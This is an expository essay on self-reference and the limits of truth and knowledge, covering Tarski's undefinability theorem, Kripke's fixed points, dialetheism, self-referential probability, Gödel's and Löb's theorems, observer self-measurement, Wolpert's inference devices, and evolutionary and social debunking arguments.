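D describes a calculation whose result is D itself, so it refers to itself without containing the words "this sentence". Banning such sentences would therefore mean banning arithmetic.

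The language of arithmetic, which can talk about adding and multiplying whole numbers, meets the conditions. It can define "is a prime number", and even "is the number of a sentence that follows from these axioms", but it cannot define "is the number of a true sentence of arithmetic", although the richer language of set theory can. Kripke emphasizes that the theorem is compatible with people talking about their own language. A classical language can describe its own grammar and define truth for limited classes of its own sentences, but not for all its sentences at once.

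### A hierarchy of languages

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, Tarski concluded that a definition of truth for a language belongs in another, essentially stronger language. This leads to a hierarchy of languages. The lowest can describe snow but has no word for truth. The next adds "true-1", which applies only to true sentences of the lowest language, the next adds "true-2", and so on. "This sentence is not true-1" contains "true-1", so it does not belong to the lowest language and is not true-1. This makes the sentence correct, so it is true-2. There is no contradiction, because "true-1" and "true-2" are different words.

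Tarski developed this hierarchy for formal languages, and it fits ordinary speech badly. English seems to have only one word "true". Speakers do not choose a level when they use it, and often they couldn't. In another of Kripke's examples, Nixon's former lawyer John Dean says that everything Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's remark, so each remark would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet it can be easy to tell who is right. If Dean has said something else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's remark is false, and if everything else Nixon has said about it is also false, Dean's remark is true.

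The sentence "This sentence is not true at any level" creates a revenge problem for the hierarchy. If it is true at some level, then it is not true at any level. If it is not true at any level, then things are as it describes, so it should be true at some level. Defenders reply that no language can contain the expression "true at any level", but they seem to use such an expression when they explain that every level needs a higher one to define its truth.

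Tyler Burge and others keep a single word "true" and let the context set its level, much as context determines which place "here" refers to. On this view, people who reason that the Liar sentence is defective and therefore not true have moved to a context with a wider notion of truth, where they can say so without contradiction. This plausibly describes what the reasoning feels like. But that a hidden level would avoid the paradox isn't evidence that the English word has one, and "This sentence is not true in any context" raises the problem again.

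### Kripke's fixed points

Kripke drops the condition that every sentence is either true or not true. He imagines explaining the word "true" to someone who understands the rest of the language. They may call a sentence true when they are willing to assert it, and deny that it is true when they are willing to deny it. At first, they can't judge any sentence that contains the word "true". But once they have accepted "snow is white", they can accept "'snow is white' is true", and so on.

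In each round of the process, "A is true" counts as true if A came out true in the round before, false if A came out false, and undecided otherwise. The results for six sentences follow.

| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white. | True | True | True |
| "Snow is white" is true. | Undecided | True | True |
| Nothing is true. | Undecided | False | False |
| "Nothing is true" is not true. | Undecided | Undecided | True |
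| This sentence is not true. | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| This sentence is true. | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

"Nothing is true" is a claim about every sentence, including the Liar, which never gets a truth value. Kripke can still count "nothing is true" as false, because he uses a rule from the logician Stephen Kleene that makes a claim about everything false as soon as it fails in one case, even if other cases never get a truth value. In round 2, "snow is white" counts as true, so "nothing is true" becomes false and stays false. If every other sentence were false, the truth value of "nothing is true" would depend only on itself, and it would never get one.

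A fourth round would change nothing in the table. Kripke proves that every language of this kind reaches a point where further rounds change nothing, however many sentences it has. A sentence that gets a truth value never loses it, and the language has a fixed set of sentences, so the process must eventually run out of sentences to add. In a rich language, the process can continue past infinitely many rounds. For instance, "snow is white", "it is true that snow is white" and so on form an infinite series, and the claim that every sentence in the series is true can get a truth value only after all of them have.

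The result is a fixed point of the procedure, like the forecasts that remained correct after publication. At a fixed point, any sentence A has the same status as "A is true". The language therefore contains its own truth predicate, a word that applies to exactly the true sentences of that language. This does not contradict Tarski, whose proof assumed that every sentence has a truth value.

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a truth value in this process. He also distinguishes paradoxical sentences from merely empty ones. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded but merely empty, because one could count it as true, or as false, at the start and no later round would overturn that choice. The Liar is paradoxical because the next round would reverse either choice.

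The revenge problem arises from the word "undecided". Kripke's process never makes the Liar true, so we want to say that the Liar is not true. But in his language that sentence is the Liar itself, so it is undecided too. We can say that the Liar is not true only in another language, which describes the process from outside, and Kripke admits that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains. The philosopher Hartry Field and others add a word such as "determinately", so that they can say within the language that the Liar is not determinately true. The new word also allows a new paradoxical sentence, "This sentence is not determinately true", and Field responds with infinitely many stronger versions of "determinately".

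Another option, which Kripke calls "closing off", is to stop the process and count every undecided sentence as not true. One can then say that the Liar is not true. But saying this asserts the Liar while denying that it is true, so T-In fails for it. One also can't adopt the rule that whatever one has proved is true. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) notes that this rule and T-Out are enough for a contradiction, even without the rest of T-In. From T-Out one can prove that L is not true. This proves L, so by the rule L is true.

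Closing off helps Gamester's critics, who found it hard to say which sentences T-In fails for. The logician Vann McGee showed in 1992 that keeping as many instances of the truth schema as possible without contradiction doesn't settle the matter, because there are uncountably many ways to do it, and no mechanical procedure could list all the instances that any of them keeps. A better answer is that the schema holds for grounded sentences, such as "snow is white", whose truth value can ultimately be traced to sentences without the word "true". Gamester would still say that a property for which the schema sometimes fails is not quite truth, but it is hard to see why a failure that comes from the Liar's circularity should affect a sentence about snow.

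### Priest's true contradictions

The philosopher Graham Priest accepts the argument about L and its conclusion that the Liar is both true and not true, and so is a true contradiction. He rejects the step from one contradiction to every other claim. Beall and Glanzberg, in *Notes to Liar Paradox*, credit the logic he uses to F. G. Asenjo, who proposed it in 1966. They credit the word "dialetheism", for the view that some contradictions are true, to Priest and Richard Routley.

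The suspicious step in the proof that the moon is smooth is the last one. "L is true or the moon is smooth" holds because L is true. The last step rules out the first half because L is also not true, which leaves "the moon is smooth." But if L is both true and not true, its not being true does not rule out the first half. The "or" sentence can hold because of L alone, so nothing follows about the moon.

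Giving up this form of inference is a problem because people use it constantly. If someone's keys are in the drawer or in their coat, and they are not in the drawer, they must be in the coat. Priest can say that the inference is safe when there is no contradiction about the keys, and such contradictions are presumably rare. Accepting that the Liar is both true and not true therefore doesn't commit him to saying the same about "the moon has craters", or to letting people contradict themselves whenever they like.

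Priest can say that the Liar is both true and false, but he also needs to say that ordinary sentences such as "the moon has craters" are *just* true, and this creates a revenge problem. Consider the sentence "This sentence is not just true". If it is just true, then it isn't. If it is not just true, then it is true, and it must also be false. But if it is false, it is just true after all. Priest can accept this as one more contradiction, but then "just true" no longer excludes being false, which was the point of the phrase. Some philosophers think this leaves him unable to express ordinary disagreement, while others think nobody's words can guarantee consistency.

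Another difficulty comes from Curry's paradox, which doesn't use the word "not". Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then 1 = 0".

1. Suppose C is true. By T-Out, if C is true, then 1 = 0. So 1 = 0.
2. Line 1 shows that if C is true, then 1 = 0. But that is C.
3. By T-In, C is true.
4. By lines 2 and 3, 1 = 0.

Accepting contradictions does not help, because the conclusion is a false statement about numbers rather than a contradiction about C. To avoid it, Priest also has to weaken the rules for "if". Some other logicians object that in line 1 the supposition is used twice, once to apply T-Out and once to reach 1 = 0, but counted only once. They think a proof should count each use. Their logics can keep both rules about truth, but restrict steps that nobody would normally question.

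### A system that describes its own probabilities

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing truth with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They consider a system that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about the probabilities the system assigns. They wanted the system to be right about its own probabilities, as far as possible.

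A system that assigns probabilities to sentences can't be exactly right about all of its own probabilities. Let G be the sentence "The system assigns G a probability below one half", and suppose the system assigns 1 to every true sentence about its own probabilities and 0 to every false one. If it assigns G a probability below one half, G is true, so the probability should be 1. If it assigns G one half or more, G is false, so the probability should be 0. Both cases are contradictory. Forecasters face the same difficulty when contrary voters respond to a forecast with a sudden jump in turnout.

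Christiano and his colleagues therefore weaken the requirement slightly. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the system must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. The fractions can be arbitrarily close together, so the system can specify its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly.

- If the system assigns G a probability of 0.4, it is certain that the number lies between 0.39 and 0.41. It is therefore certain of G, and should have assigned 1. The same goes for any number below one half.
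- If it assigns 0.6, it is certain that the number lies between 0.59 and 0.61, so it is certain that G is false and should have assigned 0. The same goes for any number above one half.
- If it assigns exactly 0.5, it is certain that the number lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. None of this tells it whether the number is below one half, so it can consistently remain undecided and give G a probability of 0.5.

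They use a generalization of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a system can meet this requirement for every sentence of the language at once. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no practical way to calculate them. In 2016, researchers at the institute published logical induction, a method that a computer can carry out, though very slowly. It revises its probabilities each day, and the probabilities it gives to a series of sentences like G, one for each day, approach one half. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead applies Kripke's construction to probability.

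The 2013 result shows that a system can contain a great deal of information about the probabilities it assigns, but probability is still not the same as truth. G is false because the system assigns it exactly 0.5, which is not below one half. This can be proved from outside the system but not within it. A sentence with a higher threshold causes a worse problem. Let H be "The system assigns H a probability below 1". If the system assigned H any probability below 1, it would be certain that it had done so, meaning it would assign that statement probability 1. But that statement is H, so the system must assign H probability 1. H is therefore false, even though the system is certain of it. The system is certain that its probability for H is below 1, and also certain, for every positive fraction, that the gap is smaller than that fraction.

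This is the revenge problem for the probabilistic approach. Certainty violates T-Out because the system can be certain of something false, so "has probability 1" can't replace "is true" in every sentence. Each error is tiny in one sense, since it concerns a difference too small for any decimal to express, but H is either true or false, and the system is wrong about which.

### What it means that truth is undefinable

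A sentence can be true even if its language cannot define truth, so this limit doesn't show that truth is an illusion. Most collections of sentences are undefinable in the same way. One can list all the expressions of a language in order, starting with the shortest, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can list all the collections of its sentences, because there are too many. Most of these collections therefore have no expression that picks them out. No formula in the language of arithmetic picks out all the true sentences of arithmetic, but "7 is prime" is still one of them.

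The levels of Tarski's hierarchy do not conflict in the way that perspectives do, though a relativist might conclude from them that there is only truth-1, truth-2 and so on, each relative to a language. "Snow is white" is never true at one level and false at another. At higher levels, "true" only applies to more sentences. Kripke defines a single truth predicate and shows that each of Tarski's finite levels is that predicate restricted to certain sentences.

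Tarski's theorem would be false if nothing were true. If a language had no true sentences, an expression that applies to nothing, such as "is a number different from itself", would apply to exactly the true sentences of that language, so the language could define its own truth. Someone who denies that there is any truth can reject the theorem, because its proof relies on the truth schema, but cannot also use it as evidence that there is no truth.

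## How much a part of a system can know about the whole

The language of arithmetic can define provability but not truth. In 1931 Kurt Gödel used this difference to prove two theorems on what a formal system can establish about itself. Later theorems concern physical observers, such as instruments or people, that are part of what they observe or predict. These results limit what a particular system can prove, distinguish or predict, although people often cite them as limits on truth.

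### Proofs about one's own proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's theorems apply to a formal system under three conditions.

- A mechanical procedure can list its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.
- It is consistent, which means that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

The proof of Tarski's theorem uses a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is not true". Gödel's sentence, G, replaces "true" with "provable", so it amounts to "G is not provable in the system".

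1. Suppose the system proves G. Checking a proof takes only arithmetic, so the system also proves that it proves G.
2. "The system proves G" is the negation of G. The system has therefore proved both G and its negation, so it is inconsistent.
3. So a consistent system does not prove G.
4. This is what G claims, so G is true.

If everything the system proves about numbers is true, it does not prove the negation of G either, because the negation is false. The system therefore leaves a question about whole numbers undecided. A sentence can be true without having a proof in a given system, so this is not a paradox. Adding the axiom that the original system is consistent makes G easy to prove, but the enlarged system will have an unprovable sentence of its own.

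The system can itself carry out the reasoning in lines 1 to 3, so it proves "If the system is consistent, it does not prove G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove "The system does not prove G". But that statement is G, which a consistent system does not prove. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

A system's proof of its own consistency would not be very reassuring anyway. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026), a physics paper that states the theorem, points out that an inconsistent system proves every statement. Such a system would therefore prove its own consistency. Asking witnesses whether they are honest is similarly of little use, because the dishonest ones also say yes.

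In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that the system can prove "If the system proves P, then P" only for sentences P that it proves anyway. This conditional is T-Out with "the system proves that" in place of "it is true that". Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox and uses a sentence S, which is "If the system proves S, then P".

1. If the system proves S, it also proves P. (It can check its proof of S and so prove "The system proves S". Together with S, this gives P.) The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves line 1.
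2. Suppose the system also proves "If the system proves P, then P".
3. From lines 1 and 2, it can prove "If the system proves S, then P". But that is S, so it proves S.
4. By line 1, it proves P.

Let P be "1 = 0". A consistent system does not prove that 1 = 0, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove "If the system proves that 1 = 0, then 1 = 0" either. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that whatever it proves is true.

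Everything that a system of axioms proves may be true, even if the system cannot prove this about itself. The usual axioms of set theory can prove that every theorem of the usual axioms of arithmetic is true. Answering the same question about set theory requires relying on something else.

### An observer inside the world it observes

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains it. This result directly limits what an instrument or a person can observe. Gödel's theorems do not, because they apply to formal systems, which do not take measurements.

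Suppose a world consists of two bits, each 0 or 1. One bit is the observer, and its reading is its own value.

| Observer's bit | Other bit | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a world consists of two bits and one of them is the observer's memory, the world has four possible states but the observer has only two possible readings, so each reading fits two states. A larger memory does not solve the problem, because the memory is also part of the world. An observer with ten bits, in a world with one other bit, has 1,024 possible readings for 2,048 states, so each reading still fits two states.

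The observer can still learn about the other bit. Suppose its own bit changes to match the other one, much as a camera's memory records what is in front of the lens. If the copying always works, a reading of 1 shows that the other bit is 1. But the observer cannot tell from the reading whether the copying worked, because if it failed, the observer's bit could be 1 while the other was 0. The reading can therefore be correct, and even reliable, without ruling out every state in which it would be wrong.

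Counting states is not enough to rule out a complete record if the observer is infinite, because an infinite collection can match a part of itself one to one, as in Royce's map. Suppose the world consists of an observer with an endless row of bits and one bit outside it. The observer could move each of its bits along one place and copy the outside bit into the gap. It would then have a complete record of the world as it was a moment ago, including its own earlier state. But the outside bit may have changed since then without affecting the observer's row. Breuer's result is therefore about *present* states. If two states of the world differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same condition in both, so its reading is the same.

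Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, similarly concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The argument resembles the Liar paradox. One fact about an observer is whether it observes a certain property perfectly. Suppose it does not, and it tries to observe whether it does. The correct result is "no", but an observer that reliably got this result would be observing perfectly after all. A second observer could check the first, but would have the same problem with its own state.

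Aerts also infers that some measurement outcomes must be uncertain in reality, not just unknown. The argument does not seem to support this, because if a second observer can find out whether the first observes perfectly, there is a fact to find out. As Aerts acknowledges, the argument is also compatible with people observing most things accurately.

Breuer's result holds for both classical and quantum systems. When an apparatus measures a particle, quantum theory can describe the two together as being in a superposition, which combines the possible outcomes. An experiment on the pair could in principle distinguish this from a state in which one outcome has occurred but nobody knows which. Breuer (1996) argues in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* that the apparatus itself cannot distinguish the two states, and may systematically register a superposition as the other kind.

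Some philosophers have suggested that a quantum observer measuring itself could learn more than an outsider could. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) disputes the usual conclusions about such cases, arguing that the observer could predict and measure two quantities that quantum theory treats as incompatible, but could not know both values at the same time.

### Questions a device cannot answer

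The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything, and could work out the whole future from them. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) argues that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts. He treats observation, prediction, memory and control as having a common mathematical structure, which he calls an inference device.

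A device has a setup and a conclusion. The setup is how someone prepares the device, including which yes-or-no question it has to answer. The conclusion is the device's answer, and the device must be able to give either one. Since the device is part of the universe, its setup and conclusion are both features of the universe's history. Wolpert gives a small example with three possible histories, and we can turn it into a weather forecast.

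| History | Setup | Conclusion | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Will it be clear?" | Yes | Clear |
| B | "Will it be cloudy?" | No | Clear |
| C | "Will it be clear?" | No | Cloudy |

The device infers the state of the sky because, for each possible state, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer about whether the sky is in that state. A function here means anything that can have different values in different histories, such as the weather or the position of a planet. In general, a device infers a function if, for every possible value, it has a setup such that in every history with that setup, the device's conclusion is "yes" if the function has that value and "no" if it does not.

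No device can infer its own conclusion. Suppose someone asks it, "Will your conclusion be 'no'?"

1. If it concludes "yes", its conclusion is not "no", so it is wrong.
2. If it concludes "no", its conclusion is "no", so the right answer was "yes" and it is wrong again.
3. No setup can therefore guarantee a correct answer to this question, so the device does not infer its own conclusion.

The proof applies to an infinitely fast computer in a finite universe without randomness, or in Wolpert's words, "even if the universe were a giant clock". It therefore does not rely on chaos, quantum theory or any limit on computing power. Giving the device more information does not guarantee a correct conclusion either, even if its program contains the very value it has to predict.

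A computer can be certain to answer a question wrongly even if the question is only about the state of the universe at a later time and doesn't mention the computer. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) describes a computer in a universe that obeys classical, deterministic laws. Under these laws, each state of the universe in which the computer displays "yes" at eleven o'clock leads to a particular state at noon. H is the set of all these noon states. At ten, the computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it displays "yes" at eleven, the universe will be in H. If it displays "no", the universe will be outside H, because in classical mechanics two different states never lead to the same one. The computer is wrong in both cases.

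The Liar sentence seems to have no consistent truth value, but the question put to the device has a correct answer. If the device concludes "yes", the correct answer was "no", and a bystander can see this from the display. The device is in the same position as a forecaster whose audience always does the opposite of what the forecast predicts.

Adding more intellects would not remove the limit. If Laplace built a second intellect to answer the questions that the first cannot answer correctly, and a third to choose between them, the three together would also form a device, and there would be a question that they could not answer correctly as a group. Two devices cannot completely cover each other's gaps either. Suppose Alice and Bob are devices that one can set up independently. Someone asks Bob, "Will Alice conclude 'yes'?" and asks Alice, "Will Bob conclude 'no'?" If both were right, Bob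 would conclude "yes" exactly when Alice did, and Alice would conclude "yes" exactly when Bob concluded "no". This is impossible, so at least one of them is wrong. Among any number of such independent devices, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others.

The 2007 paper also shows that for any given function, some device infers it, provided there are at least three possible histories, as in the weather example. So even if one device cannot infer a function, another can.

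This positive result is easier to get than it may sound, because Wolpert's definition counts answers that are right by accident. For example, the weather device in history B answers the question about clouds correctly, but it never has to do so on a cloudy day. A device can therefore pass without giving any sign of understanding. The result also concerns devices that are mathematically possible, not ones that someone has built or could build. The generous definition makes the impossibility result stronger, since no device infers everything even when answers that are accidentally right count.

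How much the limit matters depends on what people want to know. Wolpert notes that they are often interested only in a certain set of functions, and the theorem allows a device to infer all of those. An astronomer who concludes that the moon has craters does not make that conclusion false by reaching it, as could happen with a prediction about the astronomer's own next conclusion.

### A theory of everything

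Some writers draw much larger conclusions from results like these, usually by appealing to undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm gives the correct answer in every case. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, but many cases are easy, such as a program that prints "hello" and then stops.

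Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no algorithm could describe all of physical reality.

1. A computational theory of everything would be a consistent formal system with axioms that one can list and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems.
2. Its language would therefore contain true sentences that the theory could not prove.
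3. Some of these sentences describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of particular black holes.
4. So a full account of reality requires "non-algorithmic understanding".
5. A computer simulation is an algorithm, so the universe is not a simulation.

Gödel proved that the second step follows from the first, but the other steps need separate arguments. On the first step, *Quantum collapse as undecidable proposition in an Everettian multiverse* (2024) cautions that a physical theory is never just a system of symbols, because procedures such as measurements give its terms their meaning. Physicists also do not expect a set of laws to imply every fact. Newton's laws, for example, do not imply where a rock is without information about where it was before.

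Faizal and colleagues assert the third step without proving it. Gödel's unprovable sentence is about numbers, and nothing in his proof connects it to a black hole. Undecidable problems in physics give them better support. One is whether an idealized, infinitely large material has an energy gap, meaning a minimum energy needed to excite it from its lowest state. Faizal and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. They infer that any route from quantum gravity to ordinary spacetime must include steps that no algorithm can control. This does not follow, because a problem can be undecidable in general but decidable in the case that interests physicists. For example, no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, but we can still tell whether the "hello" program will stop.

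The fourth step relies on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see the truth of Gödel's sentence G, which the formal system cannot prove. But Gödel's proof shows mathematicians only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, they also need to know that the system is consistent. They may have good reasons to think so, but the argument does not show that these reasons depend on something no algorithm could do.

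In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) objects to the fifth step on the grounds that a simulation does not have to prove anything about itself in order to run. Redden's example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is either alive or dead. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But a computer can always work out the next pattern by counting each square's live neighbors.

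Redden allows that no ordinary computer could simulate the universe if getting from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem. There is no evidence that it does. The blogger wmbriggs, in *The Biggest Mistake In Science Applied To Universe As Simulation*, makes the broader objection that Gödel's theorem and similar results concern what people can know about the world, not what the world is like. The two objections show only that Gödel's theorem does not rule out that the universe is a simulation.

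Faizal and colleagues begin from singularities, where general relativity breaks down. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (Romero, 2026) reaches a more modest conclusion about them. In 1965 Penrose proved that, under certain conditions, a model of spacetime must contain a path of light that ends and that the model cannot extend. Romero argues that this theorem is about the models, and compares it to Gödel's, though people often take it to mean that strange objects called singularities exist in black holes. On this view, a singularity is a place where the model stops being able to represent spacetime, and spacetime itself need not end there.

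### Undecidable parts and quantum limits

Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, claims that undecidability spreads from a system to its parts. The supporting theorem applies when a system's output is computable from the output of one part and some other computable information. If no algorithm can compute the system's output, then none can compute that part's output either.

The proof is short and correct. If an algorithm could compute the part's output, combining it with the other information would compute the output of the whole system, which is impossible. The proof consists of applying the familiar fact that combining computable functions gives a computable function, though Bulin denies that the result merely restates this fact.

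Bulin also claims that nobody can in general approximate an undecidable system by modeling its parts, and that undecidability limits science and even experience. The theorem does not support these claims. Suppose a machine combines the signal from an uncomputable source with the ticking of an ordinary clock. The theorem applies to the source, but the clock is still predictable. And in the Game of Life, anyone can compute what each square will do next from its neighbors, although the long-term fate of the pattern is undecidable. So even if people are part of a universe with some undecidable features, it does not follow that any particular thing they want to know is undecidable.

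Others hope to explain quantum theory by a limit on self-knowledge. The physicist John Wheeler reportedly asked Gödel whether incompleteness and quantum mechanics were connected, and was thrown out of Gödel's office. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018) retells the story and develops a version of Wheeler's idea.

Szangolies starts from a toy theory by the physicist Robert Spekkens, in which a system has four possible states but an observer can know only one bit about it at any time. For example, a coin might be in any one of four numbered boxes. One test shows whether it is in box 1 or 2, and another shows whether it is in box 1 or 3. If both answers were "yes" and the coin had not moved, the observer would know that it was in box 1, which is more than one bit of information. So the second test must sometimes move the coin, which makes the first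 answer unreliable. Similarly, measuring a particle's position makes its momentum less certain.

The world with two bits also had four states, and its observer could read only one bit because the observer was part of that world. Spekkens's observer is outside the boxes, and his theory assumes the limit as a rule. Szangolies wants to derive such a rule from self-reference.

The derivation begins with a list of computer programs, each of which gives a yes-or-no answer for every state of a system. Szangolies then describes a measurement that gives the opposite of the first program's answer for the first state, the opposite of the second program's answer for the second state, and so on, so its results differ from those of every program on the list. This part is a proof, much like Cantor's proof that nobody can list all collections of sentences. The conclusion about physics also depends on the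 assumptions that physical processes correspond to computations and that every pattern of yes-or-no answers corresponds to a real measurement. Szangolies concludes that some measurements must have results that no program can produce. Someone who doubts the assumption about measurements could conclude instead that no such measurement exists.

The argument also requires infinitely many states. A coin in one of four boxes allows only sixteen patterns of yes-or-no answers, and a short program can produce each of them. Self-reference of this kind therefore cannot explain the limit in Spekkens's theory, although it might explain a limit elsewhere.

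Szangolies proposes that something similar to what Gödel's theorem describes may happen in physics, but says that the theorem itself does not cause quantum uncertainty. The proposal relies on an analogy in which the initial state of a physical system is like the axioms of a formal system and a later state is like a theorem. Even if the proposal is right, there could still be definite facts behind the uncertainty. In Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions, but people cannot know enough about them to predict every measurement. Szangolies argues that this interpretation is consistent with the result, because its predictions depend on random initial conditions that no algorithm could supply.

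### What the limits presuppose

Each of these theorems describes a truth that a certain system cannot reach, so they do not support the view that there is no objective truth. If G were not true, the formal system's failure to prove it would not leave out any truth. The observer in the two-bit world cannot tell whether the other bit is 0 or 1, but if it were neither, there would be nothing to tell. A device that answers a question about its own conclusion could not be wrong if there were no right answer. Equating truth with what a system can prove or detect would rule out the unreachable truths that these results describe.

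The results do not refute every opponent of realism. An anti-realist can still hold that truth is what *somebody* could in principle find out, since a stronger system can prove G and a bystander can read the device's display. Gamester can describe the gap without the word "true", by saying that no number encodes a proof of G and that the system does not prove this. But neither can use the theorems as evidence that how things are depends on what a particular observer can establish.

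The theorems also apply to the people who proved them. If Wolpert is right, he cannot reliably answer some questions, such as whether his next conclusion will be "no". He can still answer whether every device has such a question, because that answer does not depend on what he concludes. A person who follows the proof learns something about every device in the universe, including themselves, while being part of it.

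## Whether knowing how a belief was produced undermines it

Wolpert's theorem allows people to be right about almost everything they want to know. Whether they are right depends on how they form their beliefs. Human brains evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce, and people pick up many of their opinions from the society around them. If something other than truth shaped our beliefs, perhaps we should not trust them.

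Suppose a friend tells a traveler that the train leaves at 6:10. If the departure board shows 6:25, the traveler has evidence that the friend was wrong. If the traveler learns instead that the friend was reading last year's timetable, the traveler has a defeater, which is a reason to give up a belief or trust it less. A defeater need not show that the belief is false. The train may still leave at 6:10, because timetables do not always change. The history of a belief can show that a person has no good reason to hold it, but it seldom shows that the belief is false, because what causes a belief is usually not what makes it true.

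Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. Its general form is as follows.

1. A certain process shaped our beliefs.
2. The process favored something other than true beliefs.
3. So the process has probably led us astray.
4. So we should not trust the beliefs.

Line 3 does not follow from line 2. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, points out that natural selection favors survival and reproduction, not truth, even for beliefs about cliffs and tigers. But creatures with false beliefs about these dangers tend to die, so selection favored true ones anyway. A debunker therefore also needs a reason to think that the beliefs a process favors differ from the true ones. Debunkers have looked for such a reason in society, evolution and perception.

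### Social causes of belief

Marx and his followers argued that the ideas of the ruling class served its interests. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim extended this argument to everyone, including Marxists. He held that people's social position shapes how they think about politics and history, not just which opinions they find convenient. Critics asked whether Mannheim's social position had shaped his own thinking too.

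Mannheim denied that he was a relativist. He thought each social group saw part of the truth, and that people could compare and combine these partial views. He believed intellectuals were best placed to do this because they came from many classes and had no strong ties to any of them. He also exempted mathematics and much of natural science. But intellectuals have careers and interests too, so Mannheim needed a reason to think that social position distorts their views less than other people's.

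In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor proposed that sociologists should look for the causes of true beliefs as well as false ones, and use the same kinds of cause to explain both. He added that the sociology of knowledge must apply to itself. Some critics thought this rule would undermine his own theory. Bloor replied that they wrongly assumed a belief with social causes must be false or unjustified.

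This is a good defense of sociology, but it also protects physics, because if social causes do not discredit Bloor's theory, they do not by themselves discredit anyone else's. To debunk a particular belief, a sociologist has to show that the causes would have produced it whatever the evidence was. If a tobacco company pays for research and publishes only the studies that find no harm, its announcement that cigarettes are safe is very weak evidence that they are. But a government that pays for research on radar because it wants to win a war needs radar that works. Its interests explain why physicists studied radio waves, and also gave them a reason to get the answers right.

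### Plantinga's argument about evolution

In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used evolution to argue against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He thought that naturalists have no assurance that evolution produced reliable minds, but that God could have used evolution to produce them. He did not conclude that human minds are unreliable.

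1. Natural selection rewards behavior, so a belief matters to it only through what the believer does.
2. Many combinations of false beliefs and strange desires would lead to the same behavior as true beliefs and ordinary desires.
3. So if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is low, or nobody can say what it is.
4. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a defeater for trusting their own mind, and so for everything they believe.
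5. That includes naturalism and evolution, so nobody who sees this can rationally accept both.

Plantinga's example is a prehistoric man named Paul, who runs away from a tiger. Paul may run because he wants to stay alive and knows that tigers are dangerous. But he would also run if he thought the tiger was a friendly cat, wanted to pet it, and believed that the best way to do so was to run away.

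The trouble with this example is that Paul needs his beliefs for other purposes. If he thinks running away is how one pets an animal, he will run from any dog he wants to pet. If he thinks tigers are friendly, he will not warn his children about them. He would need a new false belief to correct the effects of each old one, and it is hard to see how evolution could keep producing them.

Plantinga has another example that avoids this difficulty. Suppose people believe that everything is a witch. When they see a ripe apple, they think "this apple-witch is ripe" and eat it. Their beliefs are false because there are no witches, but the mistake never harms them. They make it about everything, so they can still tell ripe apples from unripe ones and apples from tigers. Evolution would therefore be less likely to remove errors about what things ultimately are than errors about how they differ.

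Naturalism is a belief about what ultimately exists, so Plantinga can say that naturalists should worry about exactly these errors. A naturalist can reply that people judge such questions with the same logic and habits of checking they use elsewhere, not with a specially evolved ability. It is uncertain whether these work as well for questions about God as for questions about apples, and it would be uncertain even if people had not evolved. But uncertainty about such questions is not a defeater for everything a person believes.

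### Hoffman's argument about perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution gave people misleading perceptions as well. In Hoffman's *The Interface Theory of Perception*, he holds that natural selection generally drives accurate perceptions to extinction and replaces them with equally complex ones tuned to fitness. He compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be in quite different places on the disk, but the folder is more useful than an accurate picture of the disk would be. (On the usefulness account of truth, there would be nothing misleading about a useful perception, so Hoffman's argument requires a different account.)

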